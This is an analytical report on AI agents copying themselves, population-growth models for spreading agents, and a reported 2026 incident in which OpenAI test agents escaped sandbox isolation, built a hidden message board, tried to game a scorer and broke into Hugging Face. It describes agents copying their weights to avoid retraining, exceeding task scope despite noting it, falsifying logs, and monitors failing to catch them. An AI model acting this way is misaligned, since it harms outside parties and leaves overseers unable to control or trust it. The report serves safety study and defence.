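To test longer chains, Air and colleagues saved machines that an agent had set up and used them to attack a new target with a different flaw. The success rate for Qwen3.5-122B fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, an agent with one attempt per hop would complete all three about once in 900 tries. The copies took control of 94% and 96% of the later targets, against 64% for the original, but failed later, while moving or starting the model. The weights are the same file at every hop, but the target changed each time and the copies worked from an installation that an earlier agent had improvised, so the experiment doesn't show which of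 these caused the drop.

Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three hops. Air and colleagues rented four machines from three providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the agent on the first machine one prompt. It broke into the second machine and started a copy there, which attacked the third, and this continued until a copy was running on the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop, and ended when the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working. One chain isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that copies can pass the task along without human intervention.

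The targets were much easier to break into than real ones. Each had a single simple flaw and no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated requests. Each also stored login details where the flaw exposed them, which real web applications rarely do. The prompt named the target, and every target had suitable GPUs, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think, though they did not test this, that finding machines with GPUs that an agent can both reach and break into is probably the main bottleneck in practice.

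### Other evidence on ability and inclination

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test AI agents on the separate steps of copying themselves. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%.

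The models did best at getting money and computing power. They struggled more with installing themselves on a new machine and keeping access to it. Palisade's later results suggest that newer models have become much better at installation, at least on undefended machines. Success rates on separate steps also overstate the chance of completing the whole sequence. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect RepliBench score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try.

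AISI had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously, but models do make copies when copying serves a task they have been given. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model variants, none newer than mid-2025, inside a cluster of machines that the agents could already access. Each agent had to keep a service running while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. The instructions never mentioned copying, but 18 of the 21 variants started at least one extra instance of themselves in some runs. Only seven ever set up a separate installation that the shutdown process did not control, which was the step that would have kept the service running. Gemini 2.5 Flash started too many instances in 80% of its runs but escaped the shutdown in only 20%.

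Air and colleagues cite a more worrying experiment from 2024. Researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model had an opportunity to copy its weights to an outside server, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The researchers built the situation to provoke this behaviour, so the result shows that the inclination can arise but not how often it would in normal use.

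In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published newer experiments on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. According to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers* (2026), models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps needed to copy themselves but struggled with the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic estimated that small models would manage it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) also describes the danger as possibly months away.

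### When copying outpaces losses

A population of agents also loses members, because owners clean their machines, stolen accounts stop working and rented computing power runs out. Crawley and Tanaka describe the balance with four quantities. An attempt to add agents takes a time τ and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average, and during each period τ the population loses a fraction μ of its members. If the agents work independently, the population N changes according to

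τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

The population grows only if κq is greater than μ, which means that q must exceed μ/κ. When it does, the doubling time is

T = τ × ln 2 / (κq − μ)

Suppose an attempt takes one hour, a success adds one agent, and a tenth of the agents disappear every hour (τ = 1 hour, κ = 1, μ = 0.1). The table combines these assumptions with success rates from Palisade's tests. The results are illustrations, not forecasts, because the success rates come from undefended targets and the loss rate is invented.

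| Success rate | Where Palisade found it | Net change per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Qwen3.5-122B, third hop | −4% | halves every 17 hours |
| 9% | Qwen3.5-122B, second hop | −1% | halves every 69 hours |
| 13% | Qwen3.6-35B, first hop | +3% | doubles every 23 hours |
| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B, first hop | +9% | doubles every 7.7 hours |
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B, first hop | +23% | doubles every 3 hours |

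Near the threshold, a modest improvement in the model turns decline into growth. Of the two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models, the older one never succeeded, while the newer one would double its numbers every day. Someone watching for slow growth in the older model's population would see none and get no warning about the newer one.

Chance also matters while the population is small. With a success rate of 33% and the same loss rate, a population that starts from one agent would die out about three times in ten, because the first agents may disappear before they succeed. A few failed outbreaks would therefore be poor evidence that the next one will fail.

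The loss rate depends largely on how long intruders stay undetected. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. That figure is dated and describes intrusions in general, not AI agents. If half of the copies survived for 10 days, the population would lose only about 0.3% per hour. It would then grow if more than about one in 350 hourly attempts succeeded, and even the 6% success rate in the table would double it every 12 hours.

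If the number of agents doubled every 3 hours, one agent would become about 10^24 after 10 days, or 80 doublings. There are not that many machines, so growth would stop long before then. If a million machines were suitable, the agents would fill them after 20 doublings, or two and a half days.

Growth would also slow before the last machine. If each success adds fewer agents in proportion to the machines already taken, additions match losses when the agents hold a share of

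1 − μ/(κq)

of the suitable machines. At a success rate of 33% and a loss rate of 10%, that is 70%. At a success rate of 12%, it is only 17%. Defenders can therefore shrink the final population by finding agents faster, even if they can't eliminate it. The total harm depends at least as much on how many suitable machines exist as on the doubling time.

Household devices would give AI agents far more machines to run on, but growth would probably be slower. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that a model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware that Anthropic tested, and that a population might take days to double. A population that doubled every 3 days would grow only tenfold if it went undetected for 10 days. Its control window from 100 to 10,000 devices would be about 20 days, compared with 20 hours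 if it doubled every 3 hours. People could organise a response in 20 days, although many owners of cheap TV boxes would never install an update.

### Why such spread may be unlikely in practice

AISI judged that the models it tested up to 2025 were unlikely to copy themselves successfully under real conditions. Palisade's agents never had to search for a target or get past a defence. Gulf News notes that Anthropic's experiments did not show a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

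The time spent searching could prevent growth. Suppose the agent from the table with a 33% success rate needs three hours to find a suitable machine before each one-hour attempt. If a tenth of the agents disappear every hour, the population loses about 34% over the four hours each attempt now takes. This slightly exceeds the 33% it gains from new copies, so the population shrinks, even though the model is as good at breaking in and copying as before.

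Copying a large model is also conspicuous, because it means moving about a hundred gigabytes, and a newly busy GPU may slow down its owner's work. But large transfers and busy GPUs are normal at companies that work with AI. Palisade's agents also moved the weights in several different ways, sometimes by downloading them from the public platform Hugging Face, so a rule that detects only one kind of transfer would miss many copies.

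Criminals may have little reason to use self-copying agents, because ordinary malware already spreads automatically and needs neither a GPU nor a huge file. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reported in June on a cheap AI worm that researchers had built to spread between devices without human guidance, and some experts in that report saw no reason to panic. An agent's main advantage is that it can deal with unfamiliar machines and adapt when defenders respond, which might appeal more to a state than to a criminal. Trying an agent would cost little, because the models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests are free and a GPU that can run the smaller ones rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

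An agent copying itself on its own initiative seems less likely than someone deliberately releasing an agent that copies itself. The agent would need the inclination as well as the ability, and if it ran on a closed model, it would have to steal the weights or use a weaker model.

Uncontrolled spread by current models seems unlikely, mainly because suitable machines are scarce and hard to find. That barrier is weakening as capable models get smaller. Nobody has published a measurement of how quickly an agent finds suitable machines on the open internet, and the growth condition depends heavily on that rate.

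### Growth that starts only above a critical size

So far, each agent has worked alone, and the size of the population has made no difference to its success rate. Agents that share discoveries and divide up the work might succeed more often as their numbers grow. In their second model, Crawley and Tanaka assume that the whole population makes one joint attempt in each period τ. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN agents. The population then changes according to

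τ × dN/dt = N × (κp(N) − μ)

They treat an attempt as a search through branching possibilities and assume that each step deeper solves the same fraction of the remaining cases but multiplies the work by the same factor. Each doubling of work then reduces the probability of failure by the same percentage. If useful work is proportional to the number of agents, and a single agent succeeds with probability p1, the result is

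p(N) = 1 − (1 − p1) × N^(−β)

where β, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra agents help. Growth begins when p(N) reaches μ/κ, at a critical population size of

((1 − p1) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

Suppose that one agent succeeds 5% of the time, β is 0.1 and μ/κ is 0.5, so that p(N) = 1 − 0.95 × N^(−0.1). Doubling the population reduces the probability of failure by only about 7%, but repeated doublings bring it down to 50% at the critical size of (0.95/0.5)^10, or about 613 agents. The table also uses an attempt time of one hour, a κ of 0.2 and a μ of 0.1. Each halving or doubling time applies only at the population size shown.

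| Agents | Probability that a joint attempt succeeds | Change at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | halves in 8 hours |
| 16 | 28% | halves in 16 hours |
| 50 | 36% | halves in 24 hours |
| 613 | 50% | none |
| 1,000 | 52% | doubles in 6 days |
| 10,000 | 62% | doubles in 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 70% | doubles in 17 hours |

A laboratory that tested 50 of these agents would correctly measure a shrinking population, but it might conclude that the model can't sustain itself, which would be wrong for a population of 1,000.

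With an ordinary exponential, a careful observer can measure the growth rate while the process is still small. But a group of self-copying agents below a critical size shrinks, so watching the same 50 agents for longer shows only decline. The warning sign is that the success rate rises from 5% to 28% to 36% as the group grows, which a tester can see only by varying the number of agents. Above the critical size, the doubling time keeps getting shorter, so a control window calculated from the first doublings would be too long.

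A critical size also helps defenders. If agents work independently and κq exceeds μ, one surviving copy can restart the growth, which is why Air and colleagues warn that defenders would have to disable every copy. In the collaborative example, cutting 2,000 agents to 500 would be enough, because the rest would then die out on average. Splitting the 2,000 into 20 groups of 100 that can't communicate with each other might also work, because each group would be below the threshold.

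A population that starts small would have to pass the threshold by luck, which is very unlikely if the threshold is in the hundreds. More plausibly, someone would deploy a large population from the start. Agents could also recruit other agents that are already running, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Crawley and Tanaka count recruits as additions to the population.

### Which assumptions carry the result

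The most important assumption is that a success adds agents in proportion to the population. This could be true if one discovery, such as a way into a large computing cluster, lets every agent start another at the same time. If a success instead added a fixed 20 agents each hour while a tenth of the population disappeared each hour, the population could never settle above 200, however well the agents cooperated.

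Crawley and Tanaka also assume that machines don't run out and that the loss rate stays constant. But a group of 10,000 is probably easier to notice than a group of 10, so the loss rate may rise with the group's size. If it rises quickly enough, there may be no size at which growth begins.

The critical size is extremely sensitive to β. In the example, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises it from 613 to about 376,000, while doubling β to 0.2 lowers it to 25. The available data do little to narrow this range. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results that OpenAI published for 1, 4 and 16 agents working together. On a benchmark that asks agents to exploit known software flaws, β was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model used. On a benchmark of difficult web searches, it was between 0.11 and 0.33. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the web-search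 values give a critical size between 7 and about 290 agents. The software values give a range from at least 11,000 to more than 100 billion agents, and the upper figure is one they would in practice never reach.

Neither benchmark tests whether agents can add more agents. Each fit also uses only three points, and Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a check that the data don't contradict the model. They say the model can't show whether current agents are near a threshold.

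They also tried other assumptions about teamwork. In their main example, joint attempts by 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035, which gives a critical size of about 463 agents. If agents partly duplicate one another's work, the critical size rises to about 1,700. If communication becomes a bottleneck, there may be no critical size at all, because the success rate levels off before it reaches 20%. If agents in large groups interfere with one another, the population might grow only between about 760 and 2,600 agents and shrink above that. A critical size therefore appears under several of these assumptions but not all, and its value is far less certain than the possibility that it exists.

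### Population pacing

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure at each step how success at hacking and self-copying changes. Developers would use the measurements to estimate the critical size and keep their deployments below it. They would repeat this for every new generation of models, because the critical size is smaller for more capable models. In the example above, raising a single agent's success rate from 5% to 10% lowers the critical size from 613 to 357.

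OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on security tasks stop at 16. Nobody can tell from public data whether success on these tasks levels off between those two group sizes. Measuring this would be expensive because each data point needs many runs with a large group, but it would add little to the cost of deploying 10,000 agents.

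The estimate would need a wide safety margin. A laboratory that measures β as 0.08 when the true value is 0.1 will put the critical size at about 3,050 instead of 613. It might then deploy 2,000 agents, believing this was well below the threshold. Testing a group of the planned size avoids this extrapolation, so it is worth doing even if the model behind the proposal turns out to be wrong.

Developers could also raise the threshold by increasing losses, for example by giving agents access that expires quickly. If μ/κ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the critical size in the example increases from 613 to about 5,700. Increasing losses would also help against independent copying, and developers could do it without knowing β.

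Current safety policies put little weight on self-copying. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped it from the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a category that no longer affects releases. Population pacing would bring back tests for self-copying at the companies that adopt it. It would not affect people who run open-weight models on their own machines, where nobody limits how many agents they start.

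## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to send one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started all of these agents, so they did not multiply by copying themselves. The case matters for early detection because OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before anyone understood them.

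Two reports published on 26 August 2026 contain most of what is publicly known about the attack. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), analyses the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

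The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. But all the agents installed software from the same server, which ran a program called Artifactory, and they could leave entries there that other agents could read. Many of the test's 898 tasks appear to be impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

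About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers, and most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked.

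### The timeline

Most of the dates below are from OpenAI's report. The date the research model's training started is from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which was compiled from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Wijk and colleagues are the source for the start of the main message board and for the sudden stop on 12 July. All times are in UTC.

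| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 11 June | OpenAI starts training the persistent research model |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server |
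| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4 July | The agents' activity makes the server crash |
| 5–6 July | Responders find the break-in, pause evaluations and rebuild the server, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again at 00:06 and start a new main message board at about 23:00 |
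| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login credentials and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents get internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 and run commands on its machines from about 16:00 |
| 12 July | Most agents on the board stop at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
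| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert at 12:03; responders begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents probably attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and related models |

The reports differ on when the new board began. OpenAI lists a first entry at 16:01 on 8 July, seven hours before the first message that Wijk and colleagues found. Both times may be right, because the agent that founded the board spent about seven hours creating test entries before using one to ask for help. Other agents started a different board at about 17:00 that day, but it never became as popular.

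### Whether the growth was exponential

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. After six hours, 76 had.

| Time since first message | Agents that had posted | Messages posted | Doubling time of posting agents since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 h | 1 | 1 | |
| 3 h | 53 | 1,188 | 31 minutes |
| 6 h | 76 | 1,953 | 5.8 hours |

The number of agents that had posted grew from 1 to 53 in the first three hours, which is 5.7 doublings, and from 53 to 76 in the next three, which is only half a doubling. If the first pace had continued, about 2,800 agents would have posted after six hours. The growth was slower than linear, and messages per hour also fell, from about 400 to 255.

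A logistic curve through these three counts levels off at about 76 agents. Someone who fitted it at 05:00 on 9 July would have concluded that the board had finished growing, but roughly 1,200 agents had taken part by the end of 13 July.

The later jumps followed new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Growth from 76 to 1,200 in the remaining 115 hours corresponds to a doubling time of 29 hours, but that figure mainly reflects when OpenAI launched more agents. It also mixes two measures, because the 76 are agents that had posted and the 1,200 are all participants.

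Unlike a worm, the message board could reach only agents that had already started exploring the server, which they mostly did when they were stuck. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 22% that no model had solved. The board could therefore attract only the stuck agents running at the time, and each launch added more of them.

A busier board may have been easier to find or more attractive to join, which would make the process partly self-amplifying, but neither report measures this effect. One could test it by comparing how long new agents took to find the board when it was small and when it was large. Crawley and Tanaka's population model, which this incident inspired, counts recruits as growth but has no term for a company that keeps launching agents.

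Because of this difference, OpenAI could have kept the board small by not launching the next batch. Nobody had that option against Code Red or Slammer, because the vulnerable computers were already online when those worms appeared.

### The switch on 11 July

Participation in the attack grew much faster than the number of agents on the board. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. At 04:38 one of them got Hugging Face's servers to return internal data, and another agent repeated this and posted the method. Participation climbed steeply from about 06:00, and hundreds more agents switched to the attack around noon. In the end, over 90% took part.

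That percentage refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have joined only briefly. A rise from 20% to 90% is 2.2 doublings, too few to show whether the growth was exponential. It looks more like a step change spread over several hours. A single post could reach hundreds of agents that were already reading the board and looking for something useful to do, whereas a worm has to find its victims one at a time.

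Anyone who monitored only the work on Hugging Face would have seen a side project until that morning. By then, the number of agents that could read one another's messages had been growing for more than two days. That number was a better warning sign because it determined how quickly any discovery could spread.

People had little time to react once the switch began. Joining peaked between 08:00 and 09:00 UTC, which was 1 to 2 a.m. on a Saturday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. That afternoon, an agent first ran commands on one of Hugging Face's machines, and less than 13 hours later the group had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

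### What OpenAI's staff saw and how they read it

OpenAI detected signs of the problem several times before recognising it. The table lists these early signals. Neither report describes what acting on them would have required, so the last column is an estimate.

| Signal | Who saw it | How they read it | Probable cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: messages and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI does not say | Pausing a training run |
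| 27 June: suspicious network traffic | On-call responders | Activity from a hacking test that did not need to stop | Stopping one evaluation run |
| 5 July: a crashed server with unauthorised administrators | Incident responders | A break-in on one server | A longer pause than the two days OpenAI took |
| 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI staff | An outside attack that might affect OpenAI's data | Searching OpenAI's own logs |
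| 19 July: unusual use of internal accounts | Security responders | Unexpected behaviour by models in an evaluation | Stopping the evaluation, which OpenAI did |

Detection worked well. Agents gained administrator rights on the server at 20:15 on 26 June, and the alert came on 27 June, less than 28 hours later. The responders traced the traffic to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other machines. They had most of the important facts, but on-call staff advised that nobody had to stop the run.

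OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A test of hacking ability produces traffic that looks like hacking, so the alert had an obvious harmless explanation. The message board was harder to explain, because the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days.

The outage on 4 July made the problem obvious, and OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to the software's developer. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response, who could have acted on that information, were still unaware of the board or of what the communication between agents meant.

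The repair fixed one server but did not change the models. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could still use the earlier board and reach the internet. It later found that training had rewarded improvised communication between agents. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest new run that Wijk and colleagues studied.

Counting incidents during training might not have revealed the danger either. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while more serious kinds, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply.

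OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between the restart on 7 July and 19 July, although the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. A particular kind of network traffic had set off the June alert, and the number of agents played no direct part. In this case, a small group could set off the alarm with one conspicuous action while a much larger group could avoid it, so a growing group was not bound to be detected at any fixed size.

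Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July was a chance to connect the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only to ask about its own data. A legal duty to report incidents would not have helped at that point, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

New activity inside OpenAI's network triggered the alert of 19 July, more than eight days after agents first took data from Hugging Face. Responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation, during which agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security tools. OpenAI still had not connected the activity to Hugging Face. It made the connection the next day, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already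 replaced two of them after the attack, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's server.

### What it would have cost to act earlier

In early July, OpenAI suspended a number of evaluations for about two days and then resumed them. That pause is the best indication of how much disruption stopping a run would have caused. Stopping one run on 27 June would presumably have caused less, mainly some lost computing time and a delay in the results. By the rule for weak signals from the swine flu case, acting can be justified when it causes so little disruption, even if serious harm is unlikely.

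Waiting was far more disruptive than acting early would have been. After 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package server from its research environment and began rebuilding a whole cluster of machines. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Hugging Face also had to deal with the break-in, though it had done nothing to cause it.

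OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts its staff receive, which weakens this comparison. If there are dozens a month and nearly all are harmless, stopping a run every time would interrupt far more than one evaluation. But the June alert was unusually informative, since the responders had already confirmed that isolated agents were communicating.

Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI stopped its evaluations on 5 July, and the same behaviour returned within hours of the restart. An earlier stop would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised what the signal meant and used the time to find out why agents were communicating and to remove the shared server.

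### What ended the attack

OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack on Hugging Face. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone.

Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these runs. The agents belonged to at least two batches with different starting times, and they had not been discussing many of them running out of computing budget at once. Nobody has publicly identified the process, and OpenAI's timeline has no entry for the event. The runs ended more than a week before the alert of 19 July, so there is no sign that anyone intended this as a response.

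The sudden stop sharply reduced the number of messages but did not end the harm. Later on 12 July, the remaining agents collected production database credentials and dozens of keys for outside services. Early on 13 July, they downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories before the company locked them out. A falling number of agents would have been a poor sign that the danger was over, because a few agents could still use the access that hundreds had helped to gain.

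Agents also remained active inside OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access without repeating the earlier work. Ending a run removes its agents, but any material they have stored can help later agents progress faster.

### Why the safeguards missed it

OpenAI deliberately ran ExploitGym without the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. That made isolation especially important, but the isolation depended on a shared server with flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

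OpenAI also monitored its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but focused mainly on employees' use of coding agents and less on research runs. The behaviour that staff did notice did not fit the usual categories of security or safety incident. OpenAI now plans to define which teams must respond when models misbehave and who may stop the models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring was inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

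OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its public products would have caught the attack. It says that its filters would have flagged the ExploitGym runs as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its coding product Codex reduced the models' tendency to break into outside systems by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs that OpenAI tested.

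The claim about filters is weak evidence that OpenAI would have had a useful warning. ExploitGym tasks require hacking, so a filter for hacking would also flag harmless runs. If the filter blocked those runs, OpenAI could not take the measurements it wanted. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would likely have stopped many steps of the attack, but they did not investigate this.

The hundredfold reduction is more impressive. If it had applied evenly to the 700 or so attackers, about seven would have remained, leaving no large group to exploit each discovery. However, a small group might still have done harm, because the same agent found the Hugging Face credentials and was the first to extract internal data.

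OpenAI also claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Under its new procedure, staff should be notified within 30 minutes after the monitoring identifies worrying activity. They should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. With more than a day's warning, a response that took an hour would still have come well before the break-in.

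This is plausible because many of the agents wrote openly in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and continued anyway. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so the incident is not an independent test of it. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the monitoring raises false alarms, which determines whether staff can keep pausing work at every alarm.

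The new procedure may matter more than the better monitor, because on 27 June staff had an alert and a largely correct explanation and still let the run continue. They might have responded to another alert the same way. The new procedure would have required them to show that the activity was harmless before letting it continue.

### How far to trust the accounts

Wijk and colleagues had access that outsiders rarely get, but OpenAI set the scope of their work. They could examine events from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of their evidence dates from 7 July or later. They saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. Their scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its investigation. The account of who noticed what in May and June, and of the response after 13 July, therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

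OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, though they say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made errors that the investigators were sometimes slow to notice. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, apparently as small tests.

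These problems affect some findings more than others. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent in their collection, so they probably saw most of the activity on the board. Their conclusions about why agents joined and how well the agents cooperated are less certain. The investigators warn that the AI analysis may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

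### How serious a warning it was

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote separately that she personally saw the incident as a major warning and possibly the last one this clear. Six months earlier, known cases of cheating typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. She wrote that, compared with those cases, this one felt more than halfway to a full takeover by AI systems.

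She expects that within six months the most capable agents will probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden group of agents inside an AI company. That group could then bring in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, and she thinks they could easily have tried harder if they had been concerned with human investigators instead of an automated scorer.

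OpenAI describes the models' behaviour as an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances. The agents had impossible tasks, very large computing budgets and a shared server where they could find one another's messages. On this view, the agents were trying too hard to pass a test, and better tasks and stronger isolation would remove much of the danger. As of 13 July, the agents had also not found the general method they were seeking to fool the scorer.

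OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation, and it expects criminals and other attackers to use such groups deliberately. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that more than 100 companies signed an open letter that week warning of far more widespread AI-powered cyberattacks.

The unusual circumstances explain much of the incident, but they give little reason to expect that nothing similar will happen again. Large training runs will always contain some broken tasks, as OpenAI acknowledges, and companies will keep giving agents more time and more ways to work together. The agents also set up a new message board about three days after OpenAI erased the old one, which makes it less likely that the incident was a freak accident.

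However, Cotra's forecast goes further than the evidence. Cotra compares the cheating of early 2026 with one much larger incident, and two observations fit steady growth or a single jump as well as exponential growth. The later incident was also larger partly because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with access to the same server. OpenAI has since built a test that measures how often a model tries to break into outside systems during ExploitGym. Testing several successive models under the same conditions would show much more clearly whether this behaviour is growing, and how fast.

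## AI systems that speed up AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next models. A better model may speed up this work, so that an even better one arrives sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If the effect is strong enough, AI progress accelerates.

Faster research could bring new medicines as well as new weapons. It can cause harm if AI systems gain dangerous abilities faster than people learn to control them. Human oversight, for example, could fall behind. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Each week, an automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. If the number of agents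 doubled and people still read 50 transcripts a week, they would see half as large a share of the agents' work.

### Fading, steady and accelerating growth

Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, A. When A doubles, developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let E be the percentage by which the discovery of improvements speeds up when A rises by 1%, while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. If E is constant,

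dA/dt = k × A^E

where k sets the initial pace. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the one before.

If E is 0.68, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, and progress slows. If E is 1, the doubling time stays constant and growth is exponential. If E is 1.32, each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, so growth is faster than exponential.

E combines two opposing effects. Better AI helps researchers find improvements, but they tend to find the easy ones first. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, E has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research. AI companies also keep adding staff and chips, so progress could continue for years even if the feedback loop would fade on its own.

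### When each doubling takes less time

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The first n doublings then take

60 × (1 − 0.8^n) months

The first four doublings take about 35 months, and the first ten take just under 54. The table compares this process with a steady one and a fading one that start at the same pace.

| Month | Fading: each doubling takes 25% longer | Steady: each doubling takes 12 months | Accelerating: each doubling takes 20% less time |
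|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 times the starting size | 2 times | 2 times |
| 24 | 3.5 times | 4 times | 4.9 times |
| 36 | 5.7 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 48 | 8.6 times | 16 times | 150 times |
| 54 | 10 times | 23 times | 1,300 times |

After two years, the accelerating process is only 22% ahead of the steady one, a gap that a rough measure of research progress could easily miss. After four and a half years, the accelerating process is more than 50 times ahead.

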